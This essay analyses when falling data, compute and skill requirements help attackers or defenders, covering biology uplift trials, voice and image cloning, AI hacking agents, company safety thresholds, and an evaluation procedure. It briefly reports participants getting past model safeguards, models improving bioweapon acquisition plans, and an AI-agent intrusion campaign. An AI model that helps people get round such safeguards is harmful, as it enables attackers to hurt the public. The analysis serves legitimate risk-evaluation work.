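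Ten people from fields such as English and philosophy answered most of the questions over two months, alternating between working with AI and without it. Another 47 people with technical backgrounds and programming skills usually did one longer task each, under a single randomly assigned condition. The models included o3, o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Claude Opus 4 became available halfway through, but only 11% of participants used it.

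In a study by Zhang and colleagues, novices' accuracy rose with AI from about 5% to a little over 17%, or roughly three and a half times. The paper reports that they were 4.16 times as accurate (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), but that figure is an odds ratio, which compares the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong. The improvement is large and statistically clear, though many of the answers came from the same ten people.

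On a test of practical virology problems, novices scored 5.1% without AI and 27.7% with it, while experts using only the internet scored 22.2%. Novices with AI outscored experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores. The experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, so these scores do not mean the novices had become as capable as experts.

AI made no clear difference on one long virology task, where the group without it scored 58.2% and the group with it 53.4%. The researchers suggest that giving every participant the key scientific paper removed much of AI's advantage, since people no longer needed help finding the right source. This explanation is plausible, although the task had other problems, including a missing section in the instructions. If finding the source is the main obstacle, people could get the same help without AI, for example from a librarian.

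The team also reports that 89.6% of participants with AI gave no sign of difficulty getting past the models' safeguards. This is worrying, but some of them may have had difficulty without mentioning it.

### Why the results diverge

| Study and task | Participants | Models | Success with internet only | Success with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Los Alamos pilot, whole task | 10 | ChatGPT o1 | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
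| Hong and colleagues, three core tasks | 153 | Leading models of mid-2025 | 6.6% | 5.2% |
| Hong and colleagues, growing cells | 153 | Leading models of mid-2025 | 55.3% | 68.8% |
| Zhang and colleagues, questions and computer tasks | 57 | Leading models of early to mid-2025 | About 5% | Over 17% |

Bench skill explains part of the difference. Both groups in the Active Site trial rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, probably because some techniques are easier to copy from a video than from text. Over the eight weeks, participants with AI came to think it had helped them less, while those without it became more convinced it would have helped.

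Bad advice also held participants back. In a DNA assembly task, 60 of the 77 people in the AI group requested materials, and the original analysis counted 56 of them as having requested the right ones. Only 12 completed the task, which seemed to show that the obstacle was bench skill. For *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, a study for SecureBio and the research organisation RAND, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans re-examined the participants' notebooks and AI conversations. They found that many people had requested several alternatives and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 had combined materials and a method that could have worked. Choosing the right combination takes no bench skill, but the models often got it wrong.

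Of the 60 participants, 31 made a wrong choice that would have caused even a skilled experimenter to fail. Of the 29 who chose correctly, 17 failed anyway. If all 60 had chosen correctly and then succeeded at the same rate as those 29, about 25 would have finished instead of 12. That estimate is probably too high, because people who chose correctly may also have been more careful at the bench. Even so, it means more than half would have failed, so with better advice, lack of bench skill would have been the next obstacle.

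Completion rates for a long procedure can also miss gains that a single question would detect, because AI can help a great deal with one stage while hardly changing how many people finish. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a project has three stages, and a novice has an 80% chance of passing each of the first two and a 10% chance of passing the third. The chance of passing all three is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.1, or 6.4%. If AI made the first stage certain, the total would rise only to 8%. If it instead raised the third stage from 10% to 30%, the total would triple to 19%.

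Novices may also get less from a model than it can provide. In the written study, the models working alone often outperformed the novices who used them. On one test of molecular biology, the best model scored 49.2% and novices with AI scored 25.3%. A beginner may not know what to ask or when to distrust an answer. In the Active Site trial, 40% of the AI group never showed the models a photograph of their work, though participants who used AI more were not clearly better at growing cells.

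### Newer models

These trials cannot show what a novice could do with a model from late 2026. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the serious mistakes that misled the Active Site participants, and cope better with badly written questions. The researchers expect future trials to find more uplift, which is reasonable, but they tested the models' advice, not whether people could carry it out.

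The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) covers models released up to October 2025. Non-experts with AI had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable virology protocol as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). The Scale AI and SecureBio study, which also used a written task, found a similar odds ratio. AISI also reports that novices in its internal studies can succeed at hard laboratory tasks with AI, and that those who used it more were more likely to succeed. It gives no success rate for people without AI, so it is unclear how much the AI helped. The link between use and success may also arise because people who get further with an experiment have more questions to ask.

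AI companies report their own trials in system cards, the safety documents that accompany new models. Two Anthropic trials tested plans on paper. Zhang and colleagues note that in the first, Claude 4 notably improved novices' plans for acquiring a biological weapon, which contributed to stricter safeguards for Opus 4. In the second, reported in the 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, biologists at PhD level scored 0.64 out of 1 with AI and 0.37 with only the internet on plans for a catastrophic scenario, but even the best plan was not fully workable.

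Written tests of the models themselves are becoming less useful. *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that many tasks no longer distinguish between models, and that recent gains are mostly in difficult tasks that may matter for real risks.

Choosing what to do next in an experiment still seems hard for AI. In *LabBench*, Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026) gave AI agents the records of real laboratory projects up to a decision and asked them for the next step. The two best agents, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41% of the grading criteria. They were good at interpreting earlier experiments, and short hints showed that they often had the knowledge they needed. The criteria were based on what each laboratory actually decided, so a sensible alternative could score badly. A novice following a well-known procedure may also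 need less judgement about what to do next than a researcher looking for a new drug.

### What the same skill is worth to students

A student, an amateur or a small laboratory can benefit from the same AI help as an attacker, and saving six days would matter to all of them. Two researchers who have never grown cells could start a project without hiring a specialist, and an amateur in a community laboratory could get advice when no one experienced is there.

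Legitimate users also benefit from partial success. A student who completes half of a procedure has learned something, and a laboratory that only needs to grow cells can stop there. An attacker gains little until every stage works, including those the Active Site trial left out, such as obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory. In that trial, people with AI help made more progress, but no more of them finished the core tasks, a result that favours legitimate users. This advantage could disappear if newer models help with the stages where most people failed.

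Most students can ask a teacher for help without the risk that an attacker would run. AI may therefore fill a more serious gap for attackers than for students, although attackers can also take a biology course.

Experienced researchers seem to face the same limit. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* describes a report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT, which found that researchers use AI a great deal but that it helps them less in the laboratory.

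The Active Site trial and the Scale AI and SecureBio study each measured skills that both legitimate and malicious users could want, but not how much those skills are worth to either group. *Safeguard-Conditioned Uplift* (2026) addresses usefulness and risk together for AI assistants in biology. A trial like Active Site's could also measure part of AI's educational value by testing whether participants can still grow cells after losing access to it. Hong and colleagues stopped collecting results on the last day of the Active Site trial, so their results cannot show whether the AI group had learned a skill or only followed good instructions.

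## What decides which side gains

The seven cases differ in who had too little data, compute or skill before the requirements fell, and in whether anyone could stop the attacks that followed. The table compares the cases.

| Case | Input that fell | Who lacked it before | Who gained access | Does the same capability defend? | Who must adopt the defence | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
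| Voice cloning | Recorded speech, from hours to seconds | Patients; fraudsters without recordings of the person they imitate | Patients, once minutes were enough; fraudsters and people who lost their speech suddenly, once seconds were enough | Hardly | Families, employers and banks | Good on the speech required, weak on how much fraud it added |
| Image cloning | Photographs, from a large set to one, and skill | Strangers lacked photographs; classmates and former partners mostly lacked skill | Anyone with one picture and an app | A little, through filters | Platforms and app stores | Good on the number of images, weak on the number of victims |
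| Fine-tuning of language models | Examples and computing power | Academics, speakers of minority languages, small criminal groups | All of these, if they can find suitable data | Sometimes, for example to sort fraud complaints | Each agency or company that wants the benefit | Good in laboratory tests, little on real misuse |
| Falling compute costs | Money | Individuals and small companies | Anyone who can download an open-weight model, some months after the leaders | Often, and leading developers have it first | Everyone the capability threatens | Good on the delay, uncertain on future training costs |
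| Published hacking tools | Skill | Beginners, including many network administrators | Beginners on both sides | Yes, for testing one's own systems | One company if it can fix the flaw for everyone, otherwise each organisation | Good that attacks follow published code, weaker on cause |
| AI hacking agents | Skill and labour | Criminals with more targets than time; organisations without security staff | Both, though defenders must also install repairs | Yes, for finding and repairing flaws | Software makers, then their users | Good that unskilled attackers can succeed, little on how many do |
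| AI help for novices in biology | Written knowledge, but not laboratory practice | Students, amateurs and would-be attackers | All of these, in part | Not directly | Governments and suppliers of DNA | Good for models of mid-2025, limited for newer ones |

Hacking tools and agents help defenders because attackers and defenders both start by looking for the same flaws. The two kinds of cloning do very little for the people they threaten, since a better voice clone does not help a listener recognise a fake voice. Whether fine-tuning and cheaper computing favour either side depends on what people use the resulting model for.

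Researchers have measured fairly well how far data, compute and skill requirements have fallen, but they have rarely measured how many attackers succeeded as a result. Any overall judgment about which side gains therefore has to rest partly on assumptions.

### A formula, with invented numbers

A simple formula makes those assumptions visible. It is an illustration and cannot calculate real effects. When a requirement falls, the change in net value is

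*b*·Δ*L* − *h*·Δ*A*·(1 − *d*)

Here Δ*L* is the number of legitimate users who become able to use the capability, and *b* is the average benefit to each. Δ*A* is the number of attackers who become able to use it, *h* is the average harm each would do without defences, and *d* is the share of that harm that defences stop.

Suppose the amount of speech needed to clone a voice falls from one hour to 30 seconds, and later to three seconds. Each new legitimate user gains $500 a year. Each new fraudster makes 100 calls a year, deceives two people and takes $10,000 from each, so *h* is $20,000. Banks and wary relatives prevent 30% of the losses.

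| Fall in speech needed | New legitimate users | New attackers | Benefit | Harm after defences | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour to 30 seconds | 100,000 | 2,000 | $50 million | $28 million | +$22 million |
| 30 seconds to 3 seconds | 5,000 | 1,000 | $2.5 million | $14 million | −$11.5 million |

The sign changes even though *b*, *h* and *d* stay the same, because the ratio of new legitimate users to new attackers falls. With these values, it takes 28 new legitimate users to offset one new attacker. Lowering the requirement to 30 seconds of audio brings in 50 for each new attacker, but lowering it to three seconds brings in only five. The numbers are invented, but there is good reason to expect the ratio to drop, since almost anyone who can record their own voice can manage 30 seconds, while a fraudster may have only a target's short voicemail greeting.

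The two changes together still produce a net gain of $10.5 million. Someone who compared only the one-hour and three-second systems would see that gain but miss that stopping at 30 seconds was better.

The fall to 30 seconds has a net benefit even if defences stop none of the harm. The fall to three seconds would break even if defences stopped 87.5% of the harm, or if each new user gained $2,800 in benefit instead of $500. A benefit that large is quite possible for people who lost their speech without warning. The net effect then depends on how much a recovered voice is worth, which better fraud statistics would not settle.

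#### What the formula leaves out

The formula covers only the access effect. It leaves out fraudsters who could already clone some voices and can now clone more, as well as existing users on both sides who may now get better results. The harm *h* should include only harm the attacker would not have caused otherwise. Adding everything up in dollars also hides that the people who benefit are rarely the people who lose their savings.

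In the economic model of cyberattacks in *The Adversarial Discount* (2026), attackers use AI to wear down the protection that defenders have paid for. The more protection there is, the more an attacker gains from AI that defeats it, so spending on defence can also lead attackers to spend more. If attackers do spend more, doubling *d* would prevent less harm than the formula implies.

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) provides a more detailed precedent for the harm side of the formula. It models nine kinds of cyberattack by multiplying four factors: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage if it does. Nine cybersecurity experts estimated AI's effect on these factors for one kind of attack, and language models simulating experts supplied estimates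 on a larger scale.

In the models, the AI systems of the time raised the total risk in seven of the nine scenarios. No single factor explained most of the increase, and neither skilled nor unskilled attackers consistently gained more from AI. The human experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about the chance of success, partly because a probability cannot exceed 1, while a number of attackers has no such limit. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures for decisions. Their experience suggests that Δ*A*, on which the voice-cloning example depends heavily, is one of the hardest terms to estimate.

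### When more investment helps defenders

The share of harm that defences stop may rise as tools get cheaper, because defenders use them too. Garfinkel and Dafoe work out when this should happen in their model of undiscovered software flaws. A program has *N* flaws. The attacker finds *A* of them and the defender finds *D*, each at random. A flaw is useful to the attacker only if the defender has not found it. As long as neither side has found everything, the expected number of useful flaws is

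*A*·(*N* − *D*)/*N*

If an attacker and a defender search equally hard for a program's ten flaws and each finds one at random, the attacker can expect to have 0.9 flaws that the defender missed. That number rises to 2.5 if each finds five, then falls to 1.6 at eight and zero at ten. Easier searching therefore helps the attacker until both sides find half of the flaws, and helps the defender after that.

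Garfinkel and Dafoe give conditions that are together sufficient for growing investment by both sides to favour attackers at first and defenders later. Fully protecting any one weak point must stop attacks there, and defenders must eventually be able to protect every weak point. Until they do, attackers must be able to exploit a gap and do some damage through that gap alone. A wall along half a border achieves little because an invader can go round it, but a wall along the whole border may keep the invader out. Missile attacks on a ship probably do not fit the pattern. The ship's own missiles would interfere with one another long before they covered every approach, so adding missiles on both sides would keep favouring the attacker. Garfinkel and Dafoe leave phishing and attacks with pathogens to future work.

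#### Testing the model on software

Firefox is the most encouraging test for defenders so far. According to Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered*, a search with Claude Opus 4.6 led to 22 security fixes in one version of the browser, and a search with an early version of Claude Mythos Preview then led to 271 in a later version. Flaws that only an expert could find used to favour attackers, who could spend months looking for just one. Mozilla argues that the flaws in a program like Firefox are finite and that defenders can now hope to find them all.

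The 271 fixes show that AI is good at finding flaws, but they don't show how many remain. The model also leaves out any new flaws that people add. Mozilla warns that AI-assisted programming could make software too complex for people to understand. New flaws could then appear as fast as defenders remove old ones.

Discovery does not seem to be slowing down. Schneier (2026), in *AI Vulnerability Finding*, quotes a social media comment that 3% of all critical software flaws ever recorded had been discovered in the previous month. Even if that figure is right, it does not show which side is gaining. In the model, a side that searches twice as hard finds twice as many flaws until none are left, so discovery can be fast both before and after the halfway point.

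A more useful measure would be how often defenders have already found the flaws that attackers find. If both sides search at random and defenders have already found about 80% of the flaws that attackers find, defenders have probably found about 80% of all flaws. Attackers and defenders who use similar AI models would find many of the same flaws, so this measure could overstate how thorough defenders are. The overlap would still favour defence, as Garfinkel and Dafoe show.

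The model's least realistic assumption is that finding a flaw removes the danger. Schneier (2026), in *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox*, agrees that the technology favours defenders, but only if they can write patches and get them to users quickly. An organisation gets no protection from the discovery until it installs the patch, which often takes months.

The model also depends on both sides investing. If *D* is zero, as it may be for a small organisation with no security staff, every flaw the attacker finds stays open, however few resources searching takes.

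#### Testing it on the other cases

A family can protect itself from voice fraud, even when the cloned voice is perfect, by always calling back on a known number. However, protecting everyone would require persuading nearly every family and finance department to adopt this habit, and better cloning software doesn't help with that.

Sexual deepfakes do not meet this condition either, because proving an image is fake does not undo the humiliation. So there is no reason to expect further investment by both sides to eventually favour the victims.

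The Bengio and colleagues report cites a study suggesting that attackers currently have the advantage in biology, and that AI may increase it. Pilz and colleagues also say that attack may be much easier than defence in biotechnology, and that the spread of some models could pose an unacceptable risk there. These judgements are about the field as a whole, whereas the Active Site trial measured only part of what an attacker would have to do and did not test defences.

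### Why some defences spread easily

Shevlane and Dafoe explain why publishing a software flaw often helps defenders once the maker has had time to prepare a patch. Programmers can usually write the patch within weeks, it removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates deliver it. Attackers could often have found the flaw themselves, so publication helps them less than it seems to.

Other fields lack some or all of these advantages. In 2003 a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key. The researcher said the only simple and completely effective remedy was to replace the whole master-key system, and new locks can't be delivered over the internet. Some viruses are very hard to vaccinate against, so knowing how to make such a virus may help an attacker much more than a doctor.

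Attackers often use AI to exploit weaknesses in social life. Shevlane and Dafoe discuss criminals who imitated a chief executive's voice on the telephone. They exploited people's habit of recognising one another by voice, which is useful and which no company can patch. Detectors may not solve the problem, because attackers can use them to discard the output that would be caught. In experiments with Grover, a model that writes fake news, researchers discarded the articles their detector caught and found the rest harder to detect. Training the detector on many of those remaining articles helped.

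Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research will harm security in a significant share of cases, and more often than publishing computer security research does. They give no measurements, but later developments in voice and image cloning largely support their argument.

The hacking cases suggest that they were too optimistic about software, since many organisations are slow to install patches. Their framework also distinguishes between solutions that one party can apply for everyone and solutions that require each potential victim to act. This is a better dividing line, and it fits the Firesheep case. Safe words are an example of the second kind, because each family has to agree its own. Outside software, suppliers who screen DNA orders could protect a whole population, although an attacker needs only one supplier that does not screen.

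It also matters whether attackers would get the capability anyway. Withholding a model achieves less if an equivalent open-weight model will appear in four months, and falling compute costs make that more likely. However, Shevlane and Dafoe do not accept that someone else's imminent publication excuses one's own. They think researchers should ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. If every developer reasoned that another would soon release the same thing, none would hold anything back.

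### The case that attackers gain more

In *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence*, Corsi, Kilian and Mallah (2024) argue that AI is broadly neutral but that attacks are often easier to develop and carry out than defences. Exploiting an existing weakness takes less planning and coordination than protecting everything. Defenders may need more sophisticated tools and cooperation between many organisations, and may have to keep adjusting as attackers adapt.

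Attackers and defenders also face different costs. According to *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), defenders keep paying for security software, monitoring, training and recovery from attacks, while an attacker can produce another convincing message for almost nothing. If the price of a message falls from a dollar to a cent, the attacker saves nearly all of that cost, but a hospital's bill for staff training stays the same.

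Attackers also gain an advantage by ignoring rules that legitimate users follow, such as the requirement that a clinic get a patient's consent before cloning their voice. They can also seek out the people least able to protect themselves. The specialists interviewed for *How Generative AI Empowers Attackers and Defenders Across the Trust & Safety Landscape* (2026) expected easier tools to bring in more attackers and widen the range of targets to include people with fewer resources. For example, attackers can now write to victims in languages the attackers do not speak.

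Attackers can also adopt a new tool the day they get it, because they have no procurement process to follow and no working service to put at risk. In a 2026 campaign, an attacker used AI agents against PaperCut, a print-management program. The security company GreyNoise found that the attacker went from an empty workspace to running code on a victim's system in just under four hours. Once the full campaign began, the attacker broke into at least 11 organisations in 26 seconds. Ticong (2026), in *AI-Orchestrated PaperCut Attack Compromises 440 Servers Across 48 Countries*, reports that 204 of the 440 or more compromised systems were in education, a sector with many poorly funded defenders.

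Even so, the attacker gained full administrative control of the network at only 12 organisations. At one of them, a US high school, this took seven minutes. Speed let the attacker reach many victims before they could react, but it did not guarantee full control of every network.

These advantages are real, but some of them exist because getting people to adopt a defence is harder than building it. A safe word is far simpler than a voice-cloning model, and AI can already repair many software flaws quickly. Corsi and colleagues are therefore more convincing on coordination than on the need for sophisticated tools.

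Corsi and colleagues' broader framework is less useful for predicting who gains, because most of its six factors can help either side. The factors are what a system can do, who has access to it, how easily people can adapt it, how it spreads, what safeguards it has, and the social and political setting. On disinformation, for example, they note that an adaptable model helps some people spread false stories and others detect them. They acknowledge that the factors still need measurable indicators.

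### Legitimate users and shared defences

The best reply to the argument that attackers gain more is that legitimate users far outnumber them. A small benefit to each user can add up to more than the harm a few attackers do. Some defences also protect people who do nothing themselves. When Firefox updates itself, for example, a school with no security staff still gets a safer browser. Such defences remove much of the advantage attackers get from choosing weak targets.

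The argument that legitimate users gain more because they outnumber malicious ones is strongest for general inputs such as cheaper computing and fine-tuning, which serve translators, scientists and small businesses as well as criminals. It also fits early reductions in a requirement, when many ordinary users still lack the input. It is much weaker for late reductions, because the number of legitimate users a change adds matters more than their total. For example, most people who want portraits of themselves could already supply 20 photographs, so asking for fewer adds few legitimate users. The argument is also weak for nudifying apps, which have hardly any legitimate users however easy or hard they are to use.

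The number of users on each side may also not determine which side gains when one attacker could do enormous harm. Suppose, again with invented figures, that AI help in biology gives a million students $500 of benefit each, or $500 million in total. If a successful biological attack would cost $100 billion, raising the chance of one by half a percentage point would cancel the whole benefit. A trial of 153 people cannot detect such a small change in the chance of so rare an event. The students' benefit may well be larger than the added risk, but the number of students is not enough to establish that.

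Shared defences work best where a single organisation controls the weak point and has a reason to fix it. Browser makers and large websites often meet both conditions. A bank can also delay a suspicious transfer even if the customer has never heard of voice cloning. Shared defences do little against an attacker who makes a deepfake with a downloaded model and sends it privately, because no company can block it. They also do little for old equipment that rarely receives updates.

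Developers could try to improve the ratio of legitimate users to attackers by restricting access. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025) predicts that tight restrictions on AI for cybersecurity would cut misuse significantly, but can also exclude independent researchers, small security companies and defenders with little money. If someone then stole the model, those defenders would face a capability they had been unable to prepare for. Restricting access can lower Δ*A*, Δ*L* and *d* in the formula together, so it helps only if the fall in attackers outweighs the other two falls.

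*The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) questions whether it is very useful to ask which side the balance favours, since the goal is to push it further towards defence in either case. That is sensible advice for a government choosing where to spend money on security, but it is less helpful to a developer deciding whether to release a voice model that needs three seconds of speech when existing models need 30. The developer has to estimate who would gain from that change and whether anyone could protect the people it puts at risk.

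## How misuse evaluations should measure input requirements

To test how far a system would help someone cause harm, misuse evaluations have to measure how little the person needs as well as how much the system can do. Many test only whether the system can do a harmful task. If an older voice model needs 30 seconds of a person's speech to produce a convincing clone and a newer one needs three seconds, the newer model adds risk, because a stranger with only a voicemail greeting can now clone the voice. An evaluator who gives both models five minutes of speech may miss this, because both will succeed. An evaluator could also miss the added risk from a hacking agent that completes the same break-in for a tenth of the money.

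### What company thresholds measure

AI companies publish frameworks that state how capable a model must be before they add safeguards. Laws in California, New York and the EU build on these frameworks, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. The table gives four thresholds from OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). OpenAI wrote its governance framework partly to meet the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

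| Threshold | Whom the model would help | What it would supply | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known biological or chemical threats (OpenAI) | Anyone with a basic relevant technical background | Expert knowledge and help with laboratory work | Tools available in 2021 |
| Cyberattacks, middle tier (OpenAI) | Small organisations | A way past the bottlenecks that limit the scale of attacks | Not stated |
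| Known biological or chemical weapons (Anthropic) | People with, for example, an undergraduate science degree | Significant help of any kind | Not stated |
| New biological or chemical weapons (Anthropic) | A team with, for example, millions of dollars and recent PhDs | The expertise of one of a small number of leading specialists | For example, the best AI models of 2023 |

Anthropic's threshold for new weapons comes closest to measuring an input requirement. It identifies a group of attackers and the shortage that Anthropic considers their "primary barrier". OpenAI's threshold for novices is less precise. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* argues that it could mean enabling 0.01% of novices or all of them. If a million people have the necessary background, that could mean 100 potential attackers or a million.

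A threshold also stops being informative once a model has crossed it. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, Astra was the company's first model to reach "Critical" for cybersecurity, the highest level. With the right tools, the model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. A successor that did the same work at a tenth of the price would get the same rating.

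The companies' rules on when to retest a model mostly depend on capability. OpenAI does reassess a model when it releases the weights or lets users fine-tune it, both of which reduce what an attacker needs. But if a model fell below its "High" threshold, OpenAI ordinarily requires no further safety measures for a smaller or compressed copy unless it has reason to expect a significant increase in capability. This is sensible for biology, since a compressed copy is unlikely to give a novice better advice, but less so for hacking, where "High" can mean removing the bottlenecks to larger attacks. If an agent costs $1,000 per break-in, an equally capable copy that costs $10 might remove bottlenecks that the original left in place. OpenAI already considers cost when it decides which kinds of risk to track, so it could also retest a model when its cost falls sharply.

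Anthropic publishes an extra risk analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model. It would not cover a cheaper model with the same abilities as an earlier one until its next general report, and it publishes those reports every three to six months.

These frameworks also leave out most of the harm from voice and image cloning. The *Preparedness Framework* covers harms on the scale of thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The governance framework includes single incidents with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses. A thousand separate frauds would meet neither definition, even if their combined losses were large. OpenAI says it deals with lesser harms in other ways.

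OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) said the company would revise its *Preparedness Framework*. The changes it described concern monitoring, alignment and security rather than the skill or money a user needs.

### A procedure for evaluators

#### Step 1: List what an attacker needs

The list should cover the whole attack, because the obstacle may lie outside the AI system. Ovadya and Whittlestone (2019), in *Reducing Malicious Use of Synthetic Media Research*, use voice cloning to show what to look for:

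- whether attackers can use a program directly or need someone with technical skill
- how easily they can reproduce the capability from what the developer has published
- how easily they can get around a consent check or remove a watermark
- whether the capability fits into an existing operation, such as a gang that already runs telephone scams
- whether conditions elsewhere help, for example if callers can easily fake a relative's number.

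Attackers must also know about the capability and believe it will help them. Ovadya and Whittlestone point out that a scammer may have to persuade a superior that voice cloning is worth the money.

#### Step 2: Find what stops each group

An evaluator should group attackers by which inputs they lack, then identify the input that most limits each group. Google DeepMind's framework does something similar for the stages of a cyberattack.

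Evaluators can check a suspected constraint by removing it. If test participants do no better with a longer recording but much better with a simple app, they lacked skill rather than recorded speech. These guesses can easily be wrong. In the Active Site trial, bad advice held back many people who had seemed to lack laboratory skill.

The form of release also affects who gains. Ovadya and Whittlestone distinguish finished software, which helps people with little skill or motivation, from models, code and data, which help people with some technical ability. A developer that plans to offer a voice model both as an app and as a download should therefore assess each release separately.

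#### Step 3: Test at several input levels

OpenAI tries to measure the most an attacker could get from a model by testing a version that almost never refuses, with the highest settings and the best available tools. Such a test helps show how bad misuse could become, but it can hide gains among less skilled users. If experts succeed 90% of the time with both an old and a new system, while novices go from 5% to 40%, an evaluator who tested only experts would report no change.

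Evaluators should also test systems with limited inputs, such as a short clip, a small budget or a beginner as the user. They can then report the success rate under each condition and the smallest input at which that rate reaches a chosen threshold. They should choose the threshold before seeing any results, so that nobody can pick one that makes the system look harmless.

OpenAI treats a single round of testing as a lower bound on capability, because users may later find better methods. For the same reason, a measured input requirement is an upper bound on the true requirement. If testers needed ten seconds of speech to clone a voice, someone else may manage with five.

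#### Step 4: Compare with what people can do already

The comparison needs two baselines. A fixed baseline, such as the tools of 2021, reveals the gradual rise in risk that Wallace and colleagues warned about, but not what the latest release adds. The developer needs to know that to make decisions about the release, so evaluators also need to compare the model with current alternatives.

The alternative must also be one that the group in question can use. An open-weight voice model is an alternative for fraudsters who can install it, but not for those who can only use a website. The claim that attackers can already get a capability elsewhere may therefore be true of only some groups.

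Developers stand to benefit from this argument. Anthropic requires its board and an oversight trust to approve a risk report if the argument plays a major role in a decision to go ahead. OpenAI may relax its safeguards if a competitor releases a dangerous model with weaker ones. It must first find that relaxing them would not meaningfully increase overall risk, announce the change, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the competitor's.

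#### Step 5: Measure legitimate and defensive gains at the same levels

A developer that measures only harm cannot tell whether a restriction is worthwhile. Anderljung and Hazell (2023), in *Protecting Society from AI Misuse*, call the problem the "Misuse-Use Tradeoff" and divide it into two ratios:

- Value ratio = (number of misuses ÷ number of uses) × (average harm of a misuse ÷ average benefit of a use)
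- Targetedness ratio = (share of misuses affected ÷ share of uses affected) × (average effect on those misuses ÷ average effect on those uses)

Multiplying the two gives the harm a restriction prevents divided by the benefit it blocks. If the result is above 1, the restriction does more good than harm, not counting the expense of running it.

For example, Anderljung and Hazell cite a program that flagged 26% of AI-written text but wrongly flagged 9% of other text. If blocking a flagged text had the same proportional effect on misuse and legitimate use, the targetedness ratio would be 2.9. Blocking would then be worthwhile only if misuse did at least 35% as much harm as legitimate use did good.

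Both ratios can change with the input level, so an average over all customers could hide a much larger share of fraudsters among those with very short clips.

For hacking agents, evaluators should measure attack and repair on the same programs. Comparing costs from practice websites in one study with costs from open-source software in another reveals little about which side gains, because one set of flaws may be easier to exploit or fix.

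Anderljung and Hazell generally prefer measures that act later, when more facts are available. For example, a bank can see that a customer is sending an unusual sum to a new account, but a voice company cannot. They think limiting a capability is justified when later measures do too little, the harm is large and the limit can be well targeted.

#### Step 6: Set a date to test again

If a requirement falls by a factor of *k* each year, it will take log(*r*/*r\**)/log(*k*) years to fall from its present level *r* to a level *r\** that a new group of attackers could meet. The next test should come well before then. At Anthropic's interval of three to six months, a requirement that halves every four months would fall by a factor of 1.7 to 2.8 between reports.

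Evaluators should run the test earlier than scheduled if the price falls sharply, a version comes out that runs on a laptop, or someone builds a simple app on a model that used to require programming. Waiting for misuse to appear is risky because generally nobody can take back a capability once it is widely available, which Ovadya and Whittlestone call an "access ratchet".

#### Step 7: Check predictions against incidents

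A capability may have no reported misuse because attackers don't know about it, can't deploy it, or tried it and found it wasn't worthwhile. Ovadya and Whittlestone give the example of Face2Face, a method for changing a person's expression in a video in real time. Three years after its invention, nobody had turned it into an easy-to-use product, so the absence of harm up to then was little evidence of what would happen if someone did.

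Before a tool is released, evaluators should write down what they expect to see at each stage of misuse. Questions on criminal forums about the tool would suggest that criminals know about it, a first confirmed case would show that someone can deploy it, and repeated use by the same group would suggest that the group finds it worthwhile.

### A voice-cloning release, worked through

All the figures in this example are invented. A company sells access to a simple voice-cloning website. It has built a new model that may need much less recorded speech to clone a voice, and it must decide whether to release the model.

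The company considers three groups of attackers. People who know the target already have plenty of recordings. Strangers who can install software can use an open-weight model that works from three seconds of speech. Other strangers cannot install a model and have only a voicemail greeting, so they are limited by having too little recorded speech.

To test the model, the company recruits pairs of relatives. One person in each pair lets the company clone their voice, and the other agrees to receive a test call sometime in the next three months. In the call, the cloned voice asks for a harmless favour. The company decides in advance that a success rate of 30% would make fraud worthwhile.

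| Speech available | Company's old model | Best rival website | New model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 seconds | 4% | 6% | 30% |
| 10 seconds | 12% | 20% | 38% |
| 30 seconds | 35% | 34% | 42% |
| 5 minutes | 44% | 43% | 46% |

With five minutes of speech, the new model looks almost the same as the old one. But the shortest tested clip that reaches 30% has fallen from 30 seconds to three. The company estimates what would happen in the first year if it released the model without restrictions:

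- 400 strangers become able to commit fraud. Each does $14,000 of harm after defences, or $5.6 million in total.
- 500 fraudsters who already had 30-second clips succeed a fifth more often, which adds $1.4 million of harm.
- 300 people who lost their speech and have only a few seconds of recordings regain their voice, worth $5,000 to each, or $1.5 million.
- 20,000 customers save time by recording less, worth $20 to each, or $0.4 million.
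- 100,000 customers with longer recordings get a better clone, worth $15 to each, or $1.5 million.

The company could require 30 seconds of speech, provided it can detect customers who repeat a shorter clip to reach that length. It could also ask the speaker to read a random sentence live. The company expects this live check to stop 75% of the added harm, deter 10% of ordinary customers, and exclude all 300 people who have lost their speech. Hospitals could confirm the identity of 240 of them.

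| Option | Benefit ($ million) | Added harm ($ million) | Net ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the old model | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Release without restrictions | 3.40 | 7.00 | −3.60 |
| Require 30 seconds | 1.50 | 1.40 | +0.10 |
| Require a live reading | 1.71 | 1.75 | −0.04 |
| Require a live reading, with a hospital exemption | 2.91 | 1.75 | +1.16 |
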